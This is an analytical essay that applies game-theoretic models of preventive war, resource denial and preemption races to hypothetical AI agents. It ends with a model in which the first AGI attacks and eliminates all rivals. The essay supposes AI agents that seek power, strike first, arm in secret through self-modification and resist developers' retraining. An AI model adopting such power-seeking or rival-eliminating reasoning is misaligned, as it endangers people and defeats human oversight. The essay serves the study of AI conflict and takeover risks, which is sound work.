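A model of preventive war needs at least two periods. Suppose the prize is worth 1 today and 1 tomorrow, and B expects to be weaker tomorrow. Let q be B's chance of winning a war today and r its chance tomorrow. Whoever wins today keeps the prize in both periods, so war today is worth 2q − b to B.

A can try to prevent the war by offering B the whole of today's prize. It can't credibly promise B much of tomorrow's, because by then A could get 1 − r − a by fighting and would not accept less. The most B can expect tomorrow is therefore r + a. No offer will stop B from attacking if

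2q − b > 1 + r + a.

Suppose q = 0.8 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. War today is then worth 1.5 to B. If B's chance of winning will fall to 0.2 tomorrow, peace is worth at most 1 + 0.3 = 1.3, so B attacks. If its chance will fall only to 0.7, B will keep at least 0.6 tomorrow, however hard A bargains. Peace is then worth at least 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, so B accepts the offer.

A fall to 0.5 is a borderline case, because peace is worth 1.6 to B if B can claim everything the two save by not fighting tomorrow, but only 1.4 if A can. In Fearon's version of the model, the rising side sets the terms, so a smaller shift is enough to cause war than in Powell's version, where the declining side makes the offers.

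Buying off a declining rival is harder when the future is long. Suppose there are ten periods instead of two, B's chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.5 after the first, and war costs each side a tenth of the prize's remaining value. War today is worth 7 to B, while peace is worth at most 6.4. B attacks even if it would get all the savings from peace, because one period's prize doesn't make up for nine periods of weakness. As the future lengthens, Powell's condition approaches the simple rule that war follows if the fall in B's chance of winning exceeds the combined cost of war as a share of the prize. AI agents that plan for centuries would be close to this limit.

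Fearon emphasises that B attacks in this model because it expects a bad settlement, not because it expects A to attack later. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing power partly because a stronger Russia could pursue a bolder policy in the Balkans, at the expense of Germany's ally Austria-Hungary, without going to war. Russia might have gained by promising restraint, but nobody would have believed the promise. Fearon thinks the fear of Russia's growth made German leaders more willing to risk war, but he does not think it caused the war by itself.

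An AI agent could lose its existence as well as its influence. If its rival will eventually be able to destroy it with near certainty and lose almost nothing in doing so, then r and a are both close to zero and the agent can expect almost nothing tomorrow. Levy argues in *Preventive War* that power is the main issue on this path to war and the specific dispute between the two sides is secondary. Preventive war is therefore closer to the elimination motive than to the resource motive.

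Power can also shift gradually. *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2015) extends the model to any number of periods and finds that a slow but persistent shift can cause war too, sometimes only after a delay. Years of peace between a rising agent and a declining one would therefore not prove that the danger had passed.

### When concessions make the rival stronger

A disputed resource can be a source of power, as computers and energy would be for AI agents. Appeasing a rival may then fail because each concession makes the rival stronger and lets it demand more. Baliga and Sjöström call this Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave, only for them to come back for more.

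In their example, the whole prize is worth 1, each side loses 0.1 by going to war, and B's chance of winning is 0.5 plus 0.4 times its share of the prize. If B holds 0.1 of the prize, its chance of winning is 0.54, so war is worth 0.44 to it, far more than its current share. Any share A gives B also makes B stronger, so B would stop gaining from war only once it held about 0.67 of the prize. A would rather fight than let B have more than 0.64, so A would not make a concession large enough to remove B's reason to fight.

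A series of small transfers can avoid the trap. Powell describes a result of Fearon's in which the two sides never fight if each concession changes the balance of power only slightly. The weaker side gives up just enough at each step to make fighting not worthwhile. The result can fail when one asset brings a sudden jump in strength, as a mountain pass might for an army. If war destroys a fixed fraction of the prize, Powell finds that the jump has to be fairly large for this to happen. Two AI agents could transfer computing time in very small amounts, but the only factory able to make advanced chips might be an asset that neither could safely concede.

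### How often states have fought such wars

Preemptive wars between states are very rare. The political scientist Dan Reiter, in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), found only three since 1816: the First World War, China's intervention in the Korean War in 1950, and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. This suggests that fear of an imminent attack alone seldom starts a war.

Preventive motives appear to be more common. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* gives a best estimate that 29 per cent of 79 major interstate wars since the Napoleonic Wars were pre-emptive or preventive. If Reiter's count is roughly right, most of that 29 per cent must have been preventive. The estimate ranges from 19 to 33 per cent depending on the coding rules, because it is hard to establish which of several motives led a government to attack. The combined share was 15 to 18 per cent between 1815 and 1900 and 30 to 39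 per cent after 1945. The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

Counting wars also can't show how often power shifts pass peacefully. According to *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018), economic shifts that are both large and rapid are exceedingly rare, so economic growth has provided few tests of the theory in its starkest form. Acquiring nuclear weapons can shift power much faster, yet the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly, which lasted from 1945 to 1949, to stop the Soviet Union from building its own weapons.

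American leaders did consider the argument for war. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried about what it would take to deter a Soviet Union with a large nuclear force, and appears to have weighed a preventive war as the alternative. *Historical Trends on Preemption* suggests that a strong moral aversion to starting wars was probably the most important reason for American restraint. Bargaining models leave this aversion out unless they count it as a disadvantage of attacking. This is a reason not to assume that a state, or an AI agent, will attack whenever its chances of victory are falling.

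### Whether the same restraints would hold for AI agents

Fearon gives two reasons to doubt that first-strike advantages often cause wars on their own. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly that striking first gave an advantage, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons before July. If the advantage had been large enough to rule out any stable division, they should already have been at war. Striking first also had political drawbacks. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, worried that if Germany looked like the aggressor, he would lose the support of the Social Democrats at home and turn British opinion against him.

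The first reason would be weaker for AI agents. Past peace is good evidence of stability only if conditions stay much the same, and agents that keep developing new means of attack could move from a stable balance to an unstable one within months. They might not notice the change until one of them was able to strike.

How much an unprovoked attack hurt an agent politically would depend on who else was present. In a world with many capable agents, the rest might unite against the attacker, and that prospect could deter an attack as effectively as British opinion was meant to deter Germany. Two agents with no powerful third party to fear would lack this restraint. An AI agent also has no voters to answer to, though it might still need people's approval if it relied on them to run its power stations.

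An AI agent's moral aversion to attacking would have to come from training. Developers might instil it more reliably than any society has in its leaders, or they might fail to instil it at all. In the Hobbesian trap, rivals also have to be able to see the aversion, because they can't tell a secretly peaceful agent from one that would attack.

According to *Preemptive War*, a teaching page from Game Theory 101, preemptive wars are rare because first-strike advantages seldom exceed the costs of war. Even the victor loses a great deal in a war between states. If AI agents could fight mostly through software and leave power stations and data centres intact, the costs a and b might both be small. A first-strike advantage too slight to matter between states could then be enough to rule out a stable peace.

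### Speed, secrecy and backup copies

A faster attack increases the first-strike advantage if the victim has no time to respond. It also leaves less time to check whether an attack is real. Baliga and Sjöström note that when a quick response is crucial, each side watches for signs that the other has decided to strike, and neither has time to clear up misunderstandings. A faulty warning system could then start a war. AI agents could analyse a warning much faster than human staff, but this would help only if attacks did not speed up as much. The risk therefore depends on the ratio between the time needed to attack and the time needed to defend.

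Backup copies, by contrast, reduce the advantage of striking first. If two agents each run in a single data centre, A might win with probability 0.9 if it strikes first (f) and 0.1 if its rival does (g). The first-strike advantage is then 0.8, which is larger than almost any plausible cost of war. If both agents spread copies across many hidden sites, striking first might raise A's chance only from 0.45 to 0.55, and a combined cost of 0.1 would be enough for peace.

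To deter a first strike, however, the copies have to be able to fight back. A stored file of model weights can preserve an agent's goals, but it cannot do anything until someone loads it onto working computers. An agent with many stored files but only one data centre would survive a first strike but be unable to retaliate. Its rival might then decide that attacking was safe, even if it was not sure of eliminating the agent.

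Hidden forces make a first strike less certain to succeed, because the attacker can't know whether it has found them all. But secrecy also makes preventive war more likely. Debs and Monteiro argue that most large and rapid power shifts come from deliberate military investment, which a rival can threaten to stop by force. If the rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat deters it and there is no war. But a side that can hide its investment may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal its new strength only when it is too late for the rival to stop it. Knowing this, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence that the other side is arming. In their model, the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely the target was not arming.

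This is a serious problem for AI agents, because an agent could improve its abilities by changing its own software, with no factory or test site for a rival to observe. The secrecy that protects an agent's backups from a first strike would also prevent the agent from showing that it was not preparing one. Whether agents could reveal some facts about themselves while hiding others depends on verification methods.

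The offence–defence balance is how much easier or cheaper it is to attack successfully than to defend. It can change as both sides become more capable. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe found a common pattern in which growing investment by both sides first favours the attacker and later the defender.

Software flaws show how this can happen. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws, each side finds any given flaw with the same probability, and the attacker can use only those the defender has missed. On average, the attacker will have 9 usable flaws if each side finds 10 per cent of them, 25 if each finds half, and about one if each finds 99 per cent. Very capable agents might therefore be safer from each other's cyberattacks than moderately capable ones, although they would first have to pass through the more dangerous stage of moderate capability.

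This result may be too hopeful. Agents that constantly rewrite their software would keep adding new flaws, so the defender might never manage to find nearly all of them. A rival could also hit a data centre with a missile, however secure its software is.

### How fast power could shift between AI agents

Shifts in power between states usually take decades, while AI systems have improved much faster. METR, which tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that a system can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and about every 196 days since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gave a doubling time of 4.2 months, using METR's stricter measure of tasks completed 80 per cent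 of the time.

A preventive motive arises when one agent gains power relative to another, which rapid progress alone doesn't cause. If two agents both double in ability every four months, the ratio between them stays constant. But if they start out equal and one begins to double every two months, it will be eight times as capable as the other after a year.

Such a change might come from AI systems speeding up their own development. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. This makes an immediate runaway lead less likely, but one could still happen later, once AI systems do more of the research.

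None of these figures measures military strength. The length of a software task that a system can complete is weak evidence of whether it could disable a rival, and METR (May 2026) considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. A rival with twice the ability but half the computers may be no stronger. The figures do suggest that any power shift between AI agents could happen within months, so a declining agent might have little time to decide whether its rival's growth was dangerous.

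### Whether a rising agent could reassure its rivals

A rising side also has reason to prevent a war. In the two-period example where B's chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.2, B attacks and the war is worth only 0.3 to A. If A could reliably limit its growth so that B's chance fell only to 0.7, B would accept peace if it got at least 1.5 over the two periods, leaving A with up to 0.5. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why rising states don't always limit their growth in this way, since states have sometimes created demilitarised zones or abandoned arms programmes to avoid being attacked.

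The hardest case is a rising side that expects to become overwhelmingly strong. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine this case for the United States, whose rivals might fear that powerful AI would give it a decisive strategic advantage. They define this as the ability to secure its preferred outcomes in every area of power and to keep that position indefinitely. They ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use such an advantage to threaten their survival. The paper is about states, but much of the reasoning also applies to AI agents.

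They identify two obstacles. Promises and penalties that matter today may mean nothing to a side that has become far more powerful. Its intentions may also change along the way, as new leaders take office or existing ones get used to dominance. An AI agent's intentions might be more stable than a government's, if Omohundro is right that such agents would try to preserve their goals. But its rival would have to know what those goals were, and trust that the agent's developers would not retrain it and that any successor it built would share its goals.

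Many familiar signals of good faith fail because an aggressive agent would send them too. Suppose a rising agent destroys some of its own resources to show that it is peaceful. An aggressive agent would destroy just as much to appear peaceful, because it plans to exploit its advantage later and so has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive attack. The rival therefore learns nothing from the gesture. Patell and Guest find the same weakness in any sacrifice that is equally large whatever a side does afterwards.

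A penalty that falls only on a side that breaks its promise is more useful, but it has to be larger than the gain from breaking it. Damage to a country's reputation probably isn't large enough, since a dominant state may no longer depend on the goodwill of others. Patell and Guest think more highly of escrow, in which the rising side hands over assets that it gets back only if it keeps its word. For AI agents, it would be hard to find assets that stay valuable to an agent about to control almost everything, and a holder strong enough to refuse to return them.

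The most complete reassurance would be to make an attack impossible, for example by building systems that lack the necessary abilities or reliably refuse to use them. This is an unsolved technical problem, and the rival would also need to be sure that no secret system existed. Abilities that are useful for ordinary science could still produce new weapons. Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is difficult to make credible when everyone is certain that one side will gain overwhelming power, though several policies combined with technical breakthroughs might succeed.

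They are more optimistic when the future is uncertain, and the two-period model supports this. In the case that ended in war, B was sure that its chance of winning would fall from 0.8 to 0.2. If B instead thinks there is an even chance of this happening, and that otherwise nothing will change, peace is worth up to 1.6 to it, more than the 1.5 it would get from attacking. A rising agent might therefore prevent an attack just by making its rival doubt that it will become dominant, or that it would abuse its dominance. But if B later learns that the shift is certain while it is still strong enough to win, it will have the same reason to attack as before.

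## Seizing resources before a rival can

An agent can weaken a rival without attacking it by being the first to take something the rival will need. Suppose a desert plain is the best remaining place for solar panels. Agent A already has all the electricity it can use for the next ten years, but it knows B will build on the plain if A does not. A may build there just to keep B from doing so. B loses nothing it owned, but it will be weaker in later disputes than if it had built on the plain.

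An agent with a denial motive acquires a resource, such as a plain, so that a rival can't have it. If it wanted only to deny the plain to its rival, it would be content for the plain to stay empty forever, whereas an agent with a resource motive would be content with an equally good plain elsewhere. Neither outcome would satisfy an agent that wanted to eliminate its rival.

It can be worth acquiring a resource at a loss to keep a rival from getting it. Suppose the plain would yield electricity worth 20 to A and would cost 50 to develop. A would leave it alone if nobody else wanted it. But if A would lose 40 in later bargaining should B own the plain, A does better to develop it and lose 30. B may reason the same way, so both end up acquiring more than they need. AI agents can have the same effect on a small scale when they fill a shared job queue with requests and others have to wait.

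### Bargaining over resources that bring power

Denying a resource to a rival makes sense only if it would strengthen the rival. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models two states that bargain repeatedly over territory that also affects their chances in war. In each period, one state proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or fights. A war eliminates the loser and ends the game. The odds of winning depend on what each side held in the previous period, because it takes time to turn new territory into military strength.

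B may concede a slice of territory even though A can demand more in the next period, because conceding gives B another period of peace on the land it keeps. If the territory is finely divisible, neither side likes to gamble, and each slice changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, A can always find a slice small enough that B does as well by conceding it as by fighting. A prefers taking the slice to fighting because a war would waste resources.

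Suppose each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory, B loses the equivalent of one period's output of the whole territory if there is a war, and both sides value a gain 10 per cent less for each period they have to wait for it. A can then take 1 per cent of the territory every period, so if they start from an even split, B will have nothing left after 50 periods. If territory had no effect on power, A could demand 10 per cent immediately but nothing more later. B's fear of becoming weaker therefore makes it resist large demands, but it still loses 10 per cent over ten periods and keeps losing territory after that.

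How far this goes depends on how strongly territory affects a side's chance of winning. Suppose the costs are the same but each extra percentage point of territory adds only half a point to that chance. A's share then settles at 70 per cent from almost any starting point, because B loses strength more slowly than it loses land and soon has a good enough chance of winning a war to refuse a smaller share. If each point of territory adds two points instead, B eventually loses everything if A begins with more than 40 per cent. If A begins with less, it has to keep making concessions until it has almost nothing, even though it makes all the offers.

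Fearon calls these two cases defence dominance and offence dominance. He uses the terms for how much a lead in resources improves the odds, not for how easy it is to attack. He shows that the pattern holds for almost any way of bargaining in which both sides can choose to fight, as long as territory keeps moving in one direction.

Even if two AI agents avoided war, therefore, only one might survive. This could happen if the stronger agent wanted only slightly more resources each time, without ever intending to eliminate the weaker one. The weaker agent could foresee this outcome and still be unable to prevent it, because no single loss would be worth a war.

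### When one concession changes the balance

Gradual concessions no longer keep the peace when one asset brings a sudden jump in power. Fearon's example is the Golan Heights, the high ground between Israel and Syria. For AI agents, such an asset might be a chip factory.

Suppose B holds 30 per cent of all resources and has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war. Gaining the factory would raise its share to 35 per cent and its chance of winning to 80 per cent. In a war, each side loses 10 per cent of everything there is to win, whoever wins, and both care about the future almost as much as the present. B can expect 40 per cent from fighting now, so it won't settle for 35 per cent or less. But once B has the factory, it could expect 70 per cent from fighting, which leaves A with at most 30 per cent. A can expect 40 per cent from fighting now, so it refuses to hand over the factory, and they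 go to war.

Both would have preferred a permanent even split, but B can't commit to stopping there. If the factory raised B's chance only to 0.65, A could hope to keep up to 0.45 afterwards and might concede the factory. Baliga and Sjöström prove a general version of this result, in which war is certain if the jump in one side's chance of winning is large enough compared with the costs of fighting.

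Smaller jumps can also be dangerous when resources come only in fixed lumps. Fearon found that a side that cares enough about the future will refuse to give up even the smallest lump to a rival that will set the terms afterwards. War then breaks out when power is moderately unequal. If the sides are nearly equal, neither is dissatisfied enough to fight, and if they are very unequal, the weaker one has too little chance of winning. This supports the old diplomatic belief that imbalances of power cause wars, but only for resources that also bring power.

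Agents can hand over computing power in small amounts, but it may strengthen the recipient very quickly. Baliga and Sjöström point out that gradual concessions keep the peace only if the side receiving them can't immediately use its new strength to attack, either because it can commit to waiting or because the conversion takes time. An army needs time to make use of new land, but an AI agent might load copies of itself onto new machines within hours, so the rival that handed over the machines would have little protection.

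An agent usually gains an advantage more slowly by controlling energy supplies. It can sell electricity in any amount, but a new power station takes years to build and is of little use without machines to use its electricity. A chip factory is the hardest of these resources to divide, and its output takes months to reach a data centre. That delay gives a rival time to respond, possibly by attacking.

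The agents could sometimes replace one large transfer with a series of small ones. In the example, A could keep the factory and deliver a fixed number of chips to B each month. B's strength would then grow gradually, and A could stop deliveries if B broke the agreement. But B would depend on A, and might refuse the deal if it expected A to stop deliveries even if B kept the agreement.

### Two agents racing for one site

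An agent can take an unowned resource without asking anyone if it gets there first. Economists study such contests as preemption games, in which each side chooses when to act and gains by acting before the other. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) presents a standard model in which two firms can each adopt a technology whose cost falls over time. A firm with no rival would wait until further savings no longer made up for the profits it was missing. When two firms compete, each has a reason to adopt slightly before the other.

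Suppose A and B both want a site worth 100 to whichever builds on it first. Building costs 140 now and 20 less each year until year 5. For simplicity, ignore anything the site would produce in the meantime. In the last column, the agent that loses the race also loses 30, because the winner will use the site to gain power.

| Year | Cost of claiming | Net gain from claiming | Advantage over losing the race, if losing costs 30 |
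|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | −40 | −10 |
| 1 | 120 | −20 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| 3 | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| 4 | 60 | 40 | 70 |
| 5 | 40 | 60 | 90 |

If A were alone, it would build in year 5 and gain 60. But if B expects this, B will build in year 4 and gain 40. A then has a reason to build in year 3, and B has a reason to build just before that. If the loser neither gains nor loses anything, each keeps trying to build first until the date reaches year 2, when building costs as much as the site is worth. The winner then gains nothing either, so the race has wiped out the 60 that A would have gained alone.

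When an agent loses 30 if its rival gets the site, the race goes further. Claiming the site at a loss of less than 30 is still better than letting the rival have it. One agent will therefore build about halfway through the first year, at a cost of 130, and both will end up 30 worse off than if the site had remained empty. Trying to deny a rival the resource can thus make a race consume more than the resource is worth.

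Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if moving first brings only a small gain, both sides may be able to wait and act late. In *Innovation in a generalized timing game*, Smirnov and Wait (2013) found other cases in which firms adopt together, or in which the second to move does better than the first. An AI agent might prefer to be second if it could copy the first one's methods and build a better power station nearby.

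Adding rivals doesn't necessarily make a race start earlier. *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014) gives an example in which a firm earns 440 per period when alone in a market and 300 when it shares the market with one other. A firm certain of going first would wait about 11.4 periods to invest, but competition between two firms brings the first investment forward to about 10.1. If a third firm could also enter, which would reduce each firm's profit to 150, the first investment would come later, at about 11.0. The firms would compete so hard to avoid being third that the second would invest soon after the first, leaving the first alone too briefly to justify the extra cost of going early.

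A head start can also end a race early. According to Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a firm that is only slightly ahead can sometimes make its rivals give up, unless one of them can leap into the lead. If one of two AI agents gave up this way, both would avoid a long race, but the other would get everything they were competing for. If each could overtake the other with a single software improvement, neither would have much reason to give up.

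### Colonists who spend everything on speed

The economist Robin Hanson applied similar reasoning to the settlement of space. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998), colonists send small craft, which he calls seeds, from star to star. Each colony grows for a while and then spends its resources on new seeds. Whoever reaches a star first keeps it, because claims would be very hard to enforce against craft travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

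Suppose each colony on the frontier usually founds two more. Some colonies could then launch sooner, with fewer resources, or send their seeds further and lose more of them on the way. They would still replace themselves, and their descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This can continue until, on average, only one of the seeds a colony launches survives to found another. A colony might then use up everything it gained by growing to build a million seeds, only one of which survives the trip and becomes its successor.

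As in the race for the site, competition uses up the gain from being first. In Hanson's argument, colonists who prefer to stay and build lasting civilisations fall behind, so the frontier ends up with those who prefer to move on, even if none of them fears a rival or wants speed for its own sake. Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary, that colonies act independently, and that the process lasts long enough for the fastest to take over. The colonists could equally be AI agents. Hammond and colleagues list selection pressures among the causes of conflict between AI agents, because competition can favour undesirable dispositions.

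How much selection changes colonists' values depends heavily on the number of generations. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists make short trips, so selection has many generations in which to act. If craft could travel directly to very distant galaxies, there might be only a few generations, and the first colonists' values could survive. An AI agent's values could also survive if it copied its goals exactly into every descendant, because selection can't act on values that never vary.

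### Secure claims and agreed borders

Both races depend on the rule that the first to arrive keeps the prize. If A and B could agree at the start on who would get the site, neither would need to build early. Suppose A builds in year 5, gains 60, and gives B 45, keeping 15 for itself. B loses 30 because A becomes more powerful, so it also comes out 15 ahead. The race would have left each of them 30 worse off.

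The agreement has to settle who owns each site without rewarding the agent that moves first. If an agent could secure a site by registering a claim, the two would race to register instead of racing to build. That would waste less, provided that registering took few resources. They could avoid a race altogether by drawing lots, or by agreeing on a border before either knew which sites were valuable.

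Agreed borders would also confine the race in space. In a 1998 mailing-list exchange, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Wei Dai suggested that regions would need to compete only where they met, so their interiors might remain largely untouched. Hanson doubted this would last long, but said someone would have to work out a model to be sure. His paper leaves property rights and coordination among colonies for further work. Hanson (2008) later wrote that whether our descendants strip their surroundings or conserve them depends on how strongly they coordinate.

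Such agreements should be easier to enforce on Earth than between the stars. A rival can see a power station being built long before it produces electricity, and can stop the work if the builder has broken an agreement. But a seed travelling at close to the speed of light arrives soon after the first sign that it is coming. Secure claims therefore depend on detecting a seizure early enough to reverse it easily.

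### Contests over colonies and strategic territory

States have often claimed territory to keep it from one another, which can lead to war even if neither side wants one. Baliga and Sjöström describe how France and Britain sent expeditions and built forts in the disputed Ohio River Valley in the 1750s. Each meant only to establish a claim, but local commanders clashed and neither government felt able to back down. The 1962 war between China and India began similarly, after both had moved forces into border regions where they had never agreed on a boundary.

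These cases show how denying a rival resources can turn into attacking it. An agent that occupies an empty site has attacked nobody, but if its rival occupies the same site, either one of them leaves or they fight. AI agents that left such decisions to many separate copies of themselves could face the same risk as governments with distant commanders.

In the late nineteenth century, Europe's great powers often raced one another for territory in Africa, but these races never led to war between them. In 1898 a small French expedition reached Fashoda, on the upper Nile, before the British. A much larger British force followed, and France withdrew after a tense dispute. Arriving first gained France little because Britain could dislodge the expedition. France may also have found it easier to back down because losing Fashoda would not make it much weaker in Europe.

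The Golan Heights are more dangerous to concede than most colonies were, because high ground gives an army an immediate advantage, while most colonies took years to add to their owner's strength, if they ever did. Fearon suggests that when small gains in territory bring large military advantages, smaller states should gradually disappear and the survivors should grow. He notes that this fits some broad histories of Europe, but he does not test it.

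### When a race for resources threatens survival

Losing a race for a resource is much less serious if the loser can still find another site, buy part of the output or force the winner out later. The danger is greatest when the winner can turn the resource into power before the loser can respond, and can't be dislodged afterwards. The loser then faces a permanent fall in its chance of winning a war, which is the condition for a preventive attack.

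Suppose A is about to occupy a site that will reduce B's chance of winning a war from 0.5 to 0.1, and each side would lose 0.1 of the total prize by fighting. The drop of 0.4 is twice the 0.2 that the two sides would lose between them, so B does better over a long future if it attacks, even if it has no use for the site.

B might be able to limit its attack to the site if it were the only one of its kind, or if A would need many years to try again. If A could quickly start again somewhere else, B would have to keep attacking new sites or disable A itself, and the conflict over one resource would become a fight over which agent survives.

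No single resource is certain to have this effect. Computing power brings strength quickly but is easy to destroy, while land is durable but brings little power until someone builds on it. The most dangerous case is an agent that can use each gain to protect everything it holds, because its rivals may have only a short time to stop it.

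## A model in which the first AI attacks all the others

The first AI agent able to disable its rivals might have only a short time to act before another agent could defend itself. In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this race. They call an outcome unipolar if one agent ends with no capable rival, and multipolar if several remain. They try to work out how likely a unipolar outcome is, given at least one AGI that plans strategically and seeks power.

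In this model, the first AI attacks only to eliminate potential rivals. Any powerful agent could carry out its plans more reliably if no one else were strong enough to stop it, so the first one has a reason to attack all the others as soon as it can.

The draft appeared on an online forum so that the two philosophers could collect comments, and no published version seems to have replaced it. The Center for AI Safety's *Simon Goldstein* page lists the paper without a journal, but that page is old.

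### Lag, attack and defence

The first agent is called A and the second B. Each goes through a period called takeoff, which begins when the agent comes into existence and ends when it is free to pursue its own goals and able to plan an attack or a defence. Takeoff lasts equally long for both, but B's begins later, by an interval called the lag time. Attack time is how long an agent needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack. Defence time is how long it needs to complete a defence. Computing power, materials and intelligence matter only because they shorten or lengthen these times.

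A can attack once its takeoff time and attack time have passed. B is safe once the lag time, its takeoff time and its defence time have passed. Takeoff time appears in both sums and cancels out, so A wins if

attack time < lag time + defence time.

Suppose takeoff lasts 90 days, B starts 20 days after A, and after takeoff an AI needs 30 days to prepare an attack or 15 to prepare a defence. A attacks on day 120, and B's defence would have been ready on day 125, so A wins by five days. If takeoff lasted a year, both dates would be 275 days later and A would still win by five days. If B needed only 5 days to prepare its defence, it would be safe on day 115 and would survive. B's developers could shorten its preparation by finding and repairing flaws in its software before takeoff, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call a defence head start.

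B starts later than A, so it must defend itself in less time than A needs to attack. Slowing both agents down can therefore help B, while speeding both up favours A unless the lag also shrinks. In an example from the paper, an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51, so A wins by one day. If scarcer resources made attack and defence each take 50% longer, A would need 150 days and B would be safe after 126. If better computers instead halved the original attack and defence times but left the lag at 51 days, A would win by 26 days.

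Nobody knows these times, but some outcomes depend only on their order. A is certain to win if a defence takes longer than an attack, even when the two agents start together. A is also certain to win if the lag is longer than the attack time, because B will still be in takeoff when the attack comes. The table lists the six possible orders with Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example probabilities.

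| Order, longest time first | Result | Example probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | A wins | 0.70 |
| Lag, defence, attack | A wins | 0.20 |
| Defence, attack, lag | A wins | 0.01 |
| Defence, lag, attack | A wins | 0.01 |
| Attack, lag, defence | Depends on the exact times | 0.04 |
| Attack, defence, lag | Depends on the exact times | 0.04 |

The four orders in which A is certain to win have a combined probability of 0.92, so the probability of a unipolar outcome is at least that high. These probabilities reflect the views of someone who expects the lag to last months and attacks and defences to take days. Orders in which the lag is longer than the attack account for 0.91 of the 0.92, so the result comes almost entirely from the assumption about the lag.

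Other assumptions lead to the opposite result. Suppose the lag averages 15 days, an attack 30 and a defence 3, and that each follows a bell curve, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1 days. On average, B is then safe 12 days before A can attack. The standard deviation of that margin is about 4.4 days, so A wins only if the margin falls almost three standard deviations below its average, which has a probability of about 0.003.

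That figure is so low partly because the example assumes very little uncertainty. If the standard deviations of the lag and the attack time were 10 days instead of 3, A's chance would be about 0.2. A forecast for AI systems that do not yet exist should probably assume at least that much uncertainty, so neither near-certain result is a good guide to what would happen.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think it fairly likely that the lag is longer than the attack and that defence is slower than attack. They cite cybersecurity research in which attackers have the advantage when both sides have invested little. The lag should be short if many projects are competing, because another project will then be close behind the leader. It should be longer if abilities improve in unpredictable jumps.

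### How sure an agent must be before attacking

In the simplest version, A attacks automatically. A more realistic A would compare what it stands to gain with what it stands to lose. Let G be how much better off A would be after a successful attack than at peace, and L how much worse off it would be after a failed one. If P is the probability of victory, attacking is worthwhile when P × G is greater than (1 − P) × L, or equivalently when

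P > L / (L + G).

| Loss from failure, as a multiple of the gain from victory | Probability of victory above which attack pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.90 |
| 19 | 0.95 |

If A would lose nothing from a failed attack, it would attack however small its chance of success. An agent that estimated its chance of success at 0.92 would attack unless it would lose at least 11.5 times as much from failure as it would gain from victory.

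The threshold also depends on how good peace is. Suppose victory is worth 1 to A and a failed attack 0.5. If peace is worth 0.6, A gains 0.4 by winning and loses 0.1 by failing, so it attacks whenever its chance of winning is above 0.2. If peace is worth 0.95, A gains 0.05 by winning and loses 0.45 by failing, so the threshold rises to 0.9. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest giving AI agents bounded utility, or making them care much less about the distant future, so that getting rid of a rival would add little to what they already have.

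They expect most attackers to see things as in the first case. If A stays at peace, its rival may get in the way of its plans, and may one day overtake and attack it. If A attacks and fails, it wastes some resources and may lose trade or suffer retaliation, but it still exists. They conclude that the first agent would almost always attack unless failure carried a substantial penalty. This is a reasonable inference from their ranking of the outcomes, but it depends mostly on that ranking. An agent that expected its victim to retaliate with full force would consider failure more than a minor setback.

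They also expect B to defend itself whenever a defence has any chance of working. Being destroyed is about equally bad for B whether or not it tried to defend itself, so it has little to lose by trying. This reasoning assumes a defence uses few resources. If a defence used resources worth a tenth as much to B as its survival, worked half the time, and had only a 5 per cent chance of being needed, B would do better without one.

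A reader commenting on the draft suggested looking for the Nash equilibrium, a pattern of choices in which neither side would gain by changing its own. Suppose A would gain as much by winning as it would lose by failing, so attacking is worthwhile only if its chance of winning is better than even. To defend itself, B must give up a tenth of the value of its survival, and the defence stops 90 per cent of attacks. If A always attacked, B would always defend itself. But A would then have only a 10 per cent chance of winning and would stop attacking, so B would stop defending itself and A would have reason to attack again. In equilibrium, A attacks with probability 1/9 and B defends itself with probability 5/9. A eliminates B about once in 18 cases, far less often than if it attacked automatically.

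Each agent in this example chooses without knowing what the other has chosen, as in the original model. If B could see A preparing an attack and still had time to respond, it would build a defence only when it needed one. A would know this and would never attack.

### When either side may attack or defend

The next version gives both agents three options, which are to attack, to defend or to get on with their other projects. If B attacks and A defends, B wins only if

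lag time + attack time < defence time.

In the earlier example, with a lag of 20 days, an attack time of 30 and a defence time of 15, B's attack would come 35 days after A's defence was ready. B's attack could realistically succeed only if A had neither attacked nor defended. If A attacked while B was preparing its own attack, B would have no defence.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that the new options change little. B will seldom risk attacking. A will seldom defend, because even if its own attack fails, it is about as well off as after a successful defence, since it still faces a hostile rival either way.

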